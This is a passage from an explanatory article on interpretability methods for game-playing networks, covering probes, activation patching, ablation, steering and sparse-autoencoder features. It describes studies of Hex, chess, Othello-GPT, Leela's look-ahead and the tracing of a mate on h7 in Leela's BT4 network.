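As a stricter control, they also moved every cell of the board to a different place, using the same rearrangement for every board, and fitted another probe to the network's activations on the shuffled boards. These boards carry the same information as the originals, but the pieces no longer form patterns that matter in Hex. The difference between the probes' accuracies on the real and shuffled boards is called selectivity. For example, hypothetical accuracies of 90% on the real boards and 65% on the shuffled ones would give a selectivity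 of 25 points.

By the end of training, the network represented most of the patterns with high selectivity, and the agent used the helpful ones to win. Patterns that could win the game at once were easiest to read in the last layers, while those useful only later were easiest to read in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues see a similar tendency in AlphaZero's chess plots, where the best layers for reading check are higher than those for reading material imbalance.

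The two kinds of test didn't always agree. During training, the agent's play began to improve before the probe results did. This is probably because the search can try out the opponent's intrusion into a bridge and find the right reply even if the network doesn't represent bridges. The concept would then enter the network as the policy learns to copy the search. The search started passing the tests before the policy alone did, which supports this explanation, but the comparison also depends on how sensitive each test is to a small improvement.

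The probes detected two ladder patterns easily, but their high accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents ladders. Selectivity was low, meaning that the probes did nearly as well with the shuffled boards. Ladders run along the edge of the board, so there may be few enough arrangements for a probe to learn them one by one.

The agent did worst on empty cells that can no longer affect the result. At the end of training it still filled such cells in 25% of the tests, and the probes for them were weaker too. The agent may recognise these cells but have had no reason to avoid them, because its training rewards a win equally however long it takes. In one game that it was sure to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Lovering and colleagues compared only overall results, so it isn't known whether the agent and the probes go wrong on the same boards.

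### Shuffling the starting position

In ordinary chess games, kings castle behind the same three pawns and knights head for the same squares, so a probe could score well by recognising familiar arrangements of pieces. Chess960 randomises the starting order of the pieces on each player's back row, which makes memorised openings useless, but the strategic ideas still apply.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used it to test a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960. They took six strategic concepts from a collection of 1,500 labelled positions from standard chess. Strong players then labelled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. These are the results for the most accurate of the three kinds of probe,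 a sparse linear one, fitted to standard positions only:

| Concept | Accuracy on standard chess | Accuracy on Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
| Advance of the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Advance of the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
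| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

The paper describes the drop as 10–20%, but the drops in its table range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts.

I'd be wary of that conclusion, since the probe was also fitted to standard chess.

The probe may have relied on features that accompany a knight outpost in ordinary games but are missing in Chess960, while the network represents outposts equally well in both. A probe on the raw board, tested on the same two sets, would help to distinguish this from a difference in how the network represents outposts, but the main results don't include one. Probes both fitted and tested on Chess960 did no better overall, but they had only 240 positions to learn from. Accuracy above 70% on unfamiliar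 positions suggests that a good part of what the probes read carries over.

Lomasov and colleagues also found that probe accuracy fell from roughly 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, and they describe the later layers as increasingly alien. The fall resembles the one for threats and material in AlphaZero and has the same two mundane explanations: the network may no longer use the information, or may store it in a form these probes can't read.

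### Is the probe doing the work?

Each of these concepts is a function of the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute any of them from the raw board. Its success then wouldn't show that the network computes the concept. This is the main reason researchers prefer linear probes, which can't compute much by themselves, and compare their results with those of probes trained on the raw input.

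A linear probe can miss information that a network contains. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, showed this with a network that compresses a chess position from 768 numbers into 32 and then reconstructs it. The reconstructions were almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must contain nearly everything about the board. Yet as training went on, a linear probe became worse at detecting from those numbers whether White had a queen. A probe made from a small neural network didn't have this problem. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, especially in a small network that must compress its information.

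### Finding only what one looks for

Researchers have to define a concept before they can probe for it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes studying a machine through human knowledge as a bias that limits what researchers can discover. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the same risk. Even if a hundred probes succeed, the network may have chosen its move because of something researchers hadn't defined.

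The definition can also be a poor match for a concept that the network does have. Newer versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson's earlier study, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), compared probes on the raw input with probes after the network's first layer, using Stockfish's old formulas as concepts. The formula for king safety matched the network poorly. In positions where the old formulas and the network disagreed about who was winning, the network was better at judging attacks on the king. The old formula often exaggerated the danger from a queen or rook that could attack immediately. The match was apparently poor because the network had learned a better way to assess king safety, not because it ignored king safety.

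### Present but unused

Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether six concepts that a probe can read from Stockfish's network also matter for play. For each concept, they removed all positions that showed it from the training data, trained a new network, and had it play 9,000 games against the normal one. Removing positions in which only one side had a bishop pair made the new network 21.7 Elo points weaker, while removing those in which only one side had a pair of knights made it 10.0 points weaker. Yet probes read the two concepts from the normal network with almost the same accuracy.

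Across the six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the loss in strength. The correlation rose to 0.83 when the researchers used the difference in accuracy between the normal network and the one trained without the concept. With a neural network as the probe, it reached 0.92. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network didn't help. Six concepts are too few to estimate such correlations precisely, and removing positions may also remove other useful lessons, as the researchers recognise. But the two pairs of pieces clearly show that probes can be equally accurate for concepts that differ in importance.

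A probe may also pick up something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Changing the board to separate the two is often impossible, because chess concepts are entangled. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is pinned to its king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so researchers can't change one concept without changing the other. They can instead keep the board the same and change the activations from which the probe reads the concept. If the network uses those activations, its later computations should change too. However, the altered activations may be so unlike anything the network normally produces that the later computations make no sense.

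## Testing whether the agent uses what it represents

To test whether a network uses a concept that a probe can read, researchers change the activations that represent the concept partway through a run. They then let the network finish and check whether its output changes as they would expect if it used the concept.

### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves, without giving it a board or the rules.

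*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that when the training games consist of random legal moves, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Training then rewards the model for telling legal moves from illegal ones, but not for preferring good moves. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the model could tell which moves were legal even in unfamiliar lines of play, so it can't simply have memorised games.

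Li and colleagues fitted probes that read the contents of each square from the activations. They then modified the activations to match a slightly different board. Suppose it is Black's turn and one row has a black disc on c4, a white disc on d4 and e4 empty. Black can play e4, because that traps the white disc. If researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads d4 as black, e4 no longer traps anything in that row. Unless another line makes e4 legal, the model should now give e4 a lower probability. The input moves are unchanged, so any difference must come from the edit. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that the model's predictions did change to fit the altered boards.

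Linear probes did poorly in this first study, so Li and colleagues used small neural networks as probes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes did poorly. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. To simplify, suppose that one direction in the activations has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Over a whole game, black and white discs give much the same mix of values, so a linear probe can read ownership from this direction but not colour.

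This discovery made editing the board much easier, because a researcher can simply add a direction to the activations, which is known as steering:

*z*′ = *z* + α*d*

Here *z* is the list of activations, *d* is the direction and α sets how far to move along it. In the simplified example, adding 2*d* changes a disc's value from −1 to +1, turning an opponent's disc into the player's own. Nanda and colleagues accurately controlled the model's predictions with this kind of vector arithmetic.

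These experiments are convincing because each edit implies a specific new set of legal moves. Simply damaging the activations could easily make a legal move less likely, but would hardly ever raise the probability of exactly the moves that the edited board allows. The results don't cover everything the model does. Li and colleagues claim control only "in certain situations", and Nanda and colleagues found hints that the model uses several separate mechanisms to predict legal moves near the end of a game. Othello-GPT also wasn't trained to win, so the experiments can't show how an agent uses a board to choose a good move.

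### Removing and swapping activations

Unlike steering, ablation doesn't require a direction with a known meaning, only a component to remove. For instance, the researcher sets the output of an attention head to zero and runs the later layers without it. If the best move loses probability, the network was relying on something the head supplied. That could be information about this particular position, or something general that the network needs to choose almost any move. Researchers therefore also ablate other components of a similar size and compare the effects.

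Activation patching replaces activations with ones from another position instead of with zeros:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the best move.
2. Run it on an altered position, perhaps with one pawn removed, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but swap in the saved activations for one square in one layer.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the new probability of the best move.

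If the probability falls sharply, the original activations on that square contained information that the network needed and the altered position lacks. The test can't detect anything the two positions share, so the choice of altered position determines what a researcher can find. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information on another square.

Researchers usually measure the effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

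log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Raw probabilities would make some large effects look small. A fall from 99% to 97% and a fall from 50% to 48% are both two percentage points, but the first lowers the odds from 99 to about 32 and the log-odds by 1.12, while the second lowers the odds from 1 to 0.92 and the log-odds by 0.08.

To convert a fall back into a probability, multiply the old odds by *e* raised to minus the fall. At 50% the odds are 1. After a fall of 1.88 they are *e*^−1.88 = 0.153, which gives a probability of 0.153 / 1.153, or about 13%. The same fall looks different from another starting point:

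| Fall in log-odds | A probability of 50% becomes | A probability of 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.50 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% |

### Choosing puzzles that are hard to guess

Jenner and colleagues used patching and ablation to test whether Leela's network looks ahead, meaning that it represents moves it may make later and uses them to choose its current move. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and comes with a best line of play of at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

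A network can solve many of these puzzles by recognising a familiar type of move. To remove such puzzles, Jenner and colleagues ran the full set through a much weaker chess network, which has 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million. They discarded every puzzle in which the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the best line. To ensure there was one clear line to look for, they also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set.

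Jenner and colleagues also needed an altered version of each position for patching. If too much changes, activations differ all over the network and patching can't isolate anything. A program made a few hundred small changes to each position, one at a time, by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a change only if it cut Leela's probability for the best move to below 10% while lowering the weak network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. This excluded obvious changes, such as a new pawn that attacks the square where the piece is about to land. They also discarded changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often just create a more attractive move. From the remaining changes, they chose the one that affected the weak network's move probabilities least.

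The altered position differs from the original in a detail that strongly affects Leela but barely affects a network that plays by simpler rules of thumb. Patching between the two positions should show where Leela processes that detail.

### Where Leela keeps the follow-up move

Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. To test this, they patched one square in one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average.

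For comparison, they excluded three squares: the targets of the first and third moves, and the square where the altered position differs. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. This comparison is demanding because it sets one square, chosen in advance, against whichever of the 61 turned out to have the largest effect.

The information on the follow-up square still has to reach the square of the first move to affect the decision. Jenner and colleagues therefore patched the output of each attention head separately. L12H12, head 12 in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight was the one that lets the first move's target square take information from the follow-up square.

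The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. When the researchers set just this one to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the head to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to help the network compute the effects of the follow-up move. Jenner and colleagues inspected the attention patterns of all 360 heads and found 22 that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow a bishop's diagonals and 29 that follow a rook's lines. If the follow-up is a rook move, the heads that follow a rook's lines could carry information from the square where the rook lands to the squares it then attacks.

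To test this, they took puzzles whose best line continues after the follow-up and stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the follow-up square. They left only the connection back to the piece's starting square, so the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in heads for other pieces or with a random square had little effect.

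The researchers also fitted a probe to read the follow-up move directly. It was modelled on the way L12H12 compares two squares. If *h*ᵧ is the list of activations for a candidate square *y* and *h*₁ is the list for the first move's target, the probe scores the candidate as

score(*y*) = (*Uh*ᵧ) · (*Vh*₁)

plus a learned constant. *U* and *V* are tables of weights that reduce each list from 768 numbers to 32, and softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities. The probe learned from 70% of the puzzles. On the rest, it identified the follow-up's target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Repeating the patching and ablation experiments with the value estimate as the output gave similar results.

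### Why the knight goes to g6

In the puzzle where Leela plays its knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving its rook from d4 to h4. The altered position differs from the original on h6. In an early layer, patching h6 has the strongest effect. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, and in the late layers g6 dominates. The network evidently uses the information about h6 to compute something on h4, the rook's future square, which then affects the score of the knight move.

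A partly faithful explanation of the knight move is therefore that Leela's preference for it depends on information about h4, where the rook will give mate. A strong player would give much the same reason, but the patching experiment provides evidence that h4 mattered to the network's decision.

What the network computes about h4 is less clear. In a comment on Jenner's blog post about the study, one reader proposed that Leela has learned a pattern several moves long. Knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a bishop or queen covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. A network that matches this pattern must also check whether the rook can get to the h-file, so patching h4 could disrupt it just as much.

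The pattern might count as look-ahead under Jenner and colleagues' broad definition if the network represents and uses the rook move. The disagreement is about how general the computation is. A general procedure should work in positions unlike those in training, while a stored pattern works only where its conditions apply. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview with Filan (2024), Jenner said the experiments don't reveal which algorithm the network uses. It might start from a desirable mate and prepare for it, or start from possible first moves and compute what could follow each.

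### Longer lines and alternative moves

If Leela has a general way of handling future moves, the same components should be involved for moves at different depths. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on the same network by extending the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of the best line, which are the player's third and fourth.

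Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on g6, and the rook then lands on a new square. In a 11223 puzzle, the opponent also captures the piece that made the third move, and the fifth move lands on a new square. In a 11233 puzzle, the fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved.

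Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles and barely any in 11233 puzzles. Similarly, patching the third move's square had the most effect when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the next move went to a different square. L12H12 also appeared to carry information back from the fifth move's square to the first's. Cruz concludes that the network reacts to certain sequences of squares wherever they occur in the line. This is some evidence that the network reuses the same mechanism, although a sequence of squares is itself a kind of pattern.

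The mechanism also varies between types of puzzle. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles, especially those that end in mate. No single head had a strong effect in three-move puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move. L12H17 mattered more in longer lines without a mate. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on an untrained network. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, but the count includes the move the network is about to make, so the seventh move is six turns away.

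Cruz then collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Each move had its own follow-up. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This resembles the Othello-GPT result more than a simple loss of accuracy would, because disrupting one plan pushes the network towards a particular alternative. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with a single best line.

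Jenner told Filan about a similar trial. In a few puzzles with two routes to mate, interfering with either route alone left the value estimate high, but interfering with both lowered it. The network seemed to take the better of the two. The team never turned this into a systematic experiment because it was difficult to find enough suitable puzzles automatically.

### How strong is the case for look-ahead?

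The experiments cover an unusual selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere, and a result from 2.5% of a puzzle collection can't show how often it does so in ordinary games. The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining 17%, where the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

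The paper says the team didn't adjust the filter's thresholds to improve the results. Jenner's blog post adds that early experiments on unfiltered puzzles gave noisy and often small effects, and that results became cleaner once the team began discarding puzzles the weak network could solve. Both accounts can be true, since the team could have chosen to use a filter without tuning its thresholds. The filter also makes sense, because easy puzzles don't require look-ahead. But the average of 1.88 measures the effect on puzzles where the researchers expected it to be strong, and even there it isn't consistent. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed basically no effect.

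The study used only puzzles that Leela solved because, when Leela fails, it may be following any of many wrong lines, and researchers wouldn't know which squares to examine. But this restriction makes the 92% probe accuracy higher than it would be in ordinary play, where the network may not represent a clear follow-up. It also excludes cases in which look-ahead works but the move is still wrong, which Sandmann and colleagues later studied.

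The result for the opponent's reply is more puzzling. Patching the reply's square has little effect unless it is also the first move's square, yet a player who calculates knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4 has to consider the capture. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. The second explanation is plausible, since a knight move that wins after the best reply would look at least as good if the network overlooked that reply. Cruz also found little effect for the opponent's second reply, although probes could read information about both replies. The network thus represents the opponent's moves, but nobody has shown that it uses them as a step-by-step calculation would.

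Interventions can also mislead by creating activations that no real board would produce. Patching does this by giving h4 activations from one position while the other 63 squares keep activations from another. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the main results, because similar disturbances to other squares and heads have much less effect.

The probe has no such support. Asked by Filan about removing the future move that the probe had found, Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often harms Leela's play, but that random changes to the activations do similar harm. The team also couldn't make Leela choose a different move by adding a direction. Steering of this kind worked on Othello-GPT, and other researchers have tried it on the plans of Sokoban agents. So the probe, though it is the experiment that most clearly concerns future moves, doesn't show that the network uses them.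 The patching and ablation experiments do show that the network uses something on the follow-up squares, but calling it a future move takes some interpretation. Look-ahead explains both sets of results better than a rule that considers only the first move, but how closely it resembles calculation remains open.

### The same network at a different skill level

The importance of a head can also depend on the strength of the player the network imitates. Maia-3 is a chess transformer trained to play like people rather than as well as possible. It takes a rating as input, so it can play like a beginner or an expert with the same parameters. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) used this to test whether the same layers matter at every rating.

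He took positions with a fork that attacks the king and queen, and ablated each of the network's 128 attention heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. For each head, he recorded how much the fork's raw score changed in either direction. He then computed the average layer at which heads mattered:

average layer = Σ(layer × effect) / Σ(effect)

For example, if a head in layer 2 has an effect of 3 and a head in layer 6 has an effect of 1, the average layer, weighted by effect, is (6 + 6) / 4 = 3. If the deeper head's effect rises to 3, the average becomes (6 + 18) / 6 = 4, even though the shallower head's effect hasn't changed.

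The real network behaved much like this. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating. One head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times more important for knight forks and reached 30% of the total effect.

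Stronger players find more forks, so the shift might only reflect the network's growing preference for the move. Litman checked this with blunders that lose a piece. These became less likely as the rating rose, but their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Some of the shift is therefore common to all moves, but knight forks shift much more than most.

The puzzle results don't support the idea that deeper layers calculate further ahead. After subtracting the shift for the best alternative move, the average moved by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. The kind of tactic mattered more. Litman worked alone and mainly tested one size of Maia-3, though he reports that initial results for a smaller and a larger version agree. If the finding holds up, an explanation that names particular heads needs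 to include the rating at which researchers tested them.

The head in layer 5 seems to connect a valuable piece's square to squares from which a knight could attack both that piece and another. This connection would be useful to a network that only recognises the shape of a fork and to one that goes on to compute the capture, so the attention pattern alone doesn't show which of these the network does.

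## Finding features nobody named and tracing one chess move

Probing, patching and ablation all start from a researcher's guess about which concept, square or attention head matters. Researchers can instead break the activations into parts automatically, look at when each part is active, and only then try to name it. Lin and colleagues did this for every layer of the Leela network BT4 and used the parts to trace single moves through the network.

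### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious parts to examine are neurons, the individual numbers computed within a feed-forward step. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has activations by giving each feature a direction in the activations instead of a number of its own:

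*x* = Σ *a*ⱼ*f*ⱼ

Here *x* is the list of activations, *f*ⱼ is the direction for feature *j*, and *a*ⱼ is the feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given input.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has two activations and three features. A knight attack has the direction (1, 0), a pin has (0, 1) and a check has (0.6, 0.8). A check of strength 5 produces the activations (3, 4). A knight attack of strength 3 would also make the first activation 3, so nobody can tell from that number which of the two is on the board.

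A sparse autoencoder is a small model that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the activations into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest feature strengths.

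If the encoder in the example uses the three directions as its weights, it turns (3, 4) into strengths of 3 for the knight attack, 4 for the pin and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the check. With K = 1, only the check remains, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. But a position with a knight attack of strength 3, a pin of strength 4 and no check would also produce (3, 4), and the autoencoder would again keep only the check, so a perfect reconstruction can come from the wrong features.

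A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a feed-forward step from the step's input, so its features describe what the step computes rather than the activations at one point. Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for each layer of BT4. Each transcoder has 16,384 features, only 30 of which are active on any given square. They trained the transcoders on 800 million squares from Lichess positions.

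### Doing the same for attention

Feed-forward steps process each square separately, so transcoders can't show how a bishop on one square affects another square. Showing this requires breaking up attention as well. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that attention heads have much the same problem as neurons. One head can do several jobs, and several heads can share one job.

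Their method imitates a layer's few dozen heads with thousands of much simpler ones. Each simple head can add only one fixed direction to a square's activations, in a varying amount, and only a few heads are active on each square. The amount on square *i* is a sum of contributions from all the squares:

*z*ᵢ = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

*A*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight from square *i* to square *j*, and *v*ⱼ is a single number read from square *j*. If a head has an activation of 2.0 on h7 and 1.8 of that comes from d3, the head mainly carries information from d3 to h7.

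He and colleagues tested the method on two language models. About a quarter of the simple heads did work that had been spread over several original heads. The simple heads aren't fully independent, because groups of them share attention weights. Lin and colleagues trained 16,384 simple heads for each layer of BT4 and treated them as features too. Below, "attention feature" means one of these simple heads.

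### Giving a feature a name

To name a feature, researchers look at the squares where it is most active and suggest what they have in common. Lin and colleagues then wrote the suggestion as a rule that a program can check. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. These are seven of the 21 features they list:

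| Suggested meaning | Type and layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | Transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Square the player's bishop can reach | Attention, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | Transcoder, 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square covered by an opponent's rook along a rank | Attention, 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | Transcoder, 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
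| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate | Transcoder, 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Starting square of the network's preferred move | Transcoder, 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The last feature is almost always right when it is active, whereas a randomly chosen square would be the starting square only about once in 64 times. But it is active on fewer than one in fifty starting squares. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which the network uses many narrow features for what the rule describes as one broad concept. The feature probably marks starting squares only in some particular kind of position, so its name is too general. When such a feature is inactive, we can infer almost nothing about whether the concept is present.

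Lin and colleagues say that precision is consistently high, particularly for rare tactics, but four of their six tactical features have a precision between 64% and 74%. They point out that the test is strict because it counts weak activity on irrelevant squares as an error. But the rule for the layer 13 feature they call a mate target is looser than the name suggests, since it only requires that the queen or rook can give check on the square.

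Three players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, also scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent the active squares looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary neurons. The players judged the features more complex than the neurons. Monroe and colleagues found features for forks and pins in Maia-3, the network that imitates human players, so features like these aren't unique to Leela.

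Several narrow features can together cover a concept. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used this idea to compare over 500 sparse autoencoders for a language model trained on chess games and a similar number for one trained on Othello games. For each fact about the board, such as a knight on f3, they collected all features that indicated it with at least 95% precision and predicted the fact whenever any of them was active. They measured how much of the board these predictions recovered. Many features only reflected surface properties of the text, but others detected pieces on particular squares, threats by a rook against a queen, or pins.

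Combining features can lower precision, because their errors add up. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small agent that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent often tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects it. For each bucket, Tan and colleagues grouped the features with at least 80% precision for the agent choosing that bucket. Each group covered every choice of its bucket, but the groups' precision averaged only 51%.

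Some individual features in that study matched the agent's strategy well. One was active at the start of an episode when the agent sent a circle to bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess between two rules. However, the training also rewarded the autoencoder for preserving information about the agent's action, which makes features for shapes and buckets less surprising. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether altering the features changed the agent's choices.

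A feature with a clear name may have nothing to do with the move. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) tried to train features that are relevant to it. The method extends earlier work on AlphaZero concepts that researchers taught to grandmasters. He paired positions from better and worse continuations of the same game, then trained one set of features to be equal in both positions and another set to be active in only one. Some features in the hand-picked examples seem to mark protected pieces and rook threats. But a probe on the contrasting features distinguished better continuations from worse ones poorly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.57. A probe on the shared features scored 0.54, although the paper's text claims that the shared features did better.

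### From features to a pathway

Lin and colleagues instead determine relevance by intervention. They steer the original network, as in the Othello-GPT experiments, but add a multiple α of one feature's own contribution, which is its strength times its direction. Setting α to −1 removes the contribution. They build a pathway for a move as follows:

1. Run the network on the position and list the active features.
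2. Remove each feature in turn and record how much the move's probability changes.
3. Keep the features with the largest effects, 200 of them in the main example.
4. Remove each of these again and record how much the later ones change.
5. Link two features if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10%, and group features with similar meanings.

For example, if removing a bishop feature lowers a later attack feature from 2.0 to 1.5, that is a 25% drop, and the two are linked. A drop to 1.9 would be only 5%, so they would not be linked.

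The result depends on removing features one at a time. If two features carry the same information, removing either one alone may have little effect, so the pathway can omit both. The choice of α matters less, because across 100 positions the probability of the network's top move changed almost in proportion to α between −2 and 2, with an average correlation of 0.96.

### The mate on h7

In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for taking the knight on g7 with a pawn and 26.1% for taking on d7 with the queen.

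The table shows what happened to the mating move when Lin and colleagues intervened. The changes in log-odds are calculated from their probabilities.

| Intervention | Probability of the mate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | |
| Cut the bishop's information in three attention features | 23.4% | −0.28 |
| Subtract twice those features' contributions | 0.7% | −4.05 |
| Copy the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% | −1.37 |
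| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% | +3.17 |
| Remove the pawn itself from the board | 91.7% | +3.31 |

For the bishop, three attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 are active on h7 and draw on information from d3. Blocking that connection in all three lowered the move's probability by only about five percentage points. Lin and colleagues suggest that other features make up for the loss because the network carries the same information in several layers. As evidence, they show that the three features write in very similar directions.

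They also subtracted twice each feature's contribution, and the mate almost disappeared, falling to 0.7%. This may have cancelled what other features add in the same direction, but it may also have gone too far, since it removes each contribution and then adds its opposite. The fall shows that the network is sensitive to this direction, but not that the move normally depends on it that much.

The rook experiment is more convincing. The attention feature for squares covered by an opponent's rook is active on g7, where the rook protects the knight, but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7 should make the network treat the pawn there as protected, in which case taking it would lose the queen. The probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. The features for the knight blocking the rook's protection and for h7 as a target for the queen disappeared, and the supposed mate-target feature fell by 31.5%.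 Like the edits to Othello-GPT's board, this change had a predictable consequence, and the network's output moved in the right direction. Copying an unrelated feature to h7 would show how much of the fall comes from disturbing that square.

So far, the explanation resembles one a chess player would give. The pawn on g2 is different because it has no part in the mate. Yet removing the layer 0 feature that detects it raised the probability of the mate to 90.6% and cut that of the pawn capture on g7 from 35.8% to 1.2%. Taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect, which is good evidence that the network registers the pawn through this feature.

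Lin and colleagues explain this as "defensive fixation". The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and they argue that the network overvalues this protection and so prefers a cautious move. They tested two steps of this explanation. Removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature for a queen exchange by 37%. Weakening that later feature directly raised the mate's probability, but only by 3.6 points. Removing the pawn feature also moved a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7. In the original position, copying this threat to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points.

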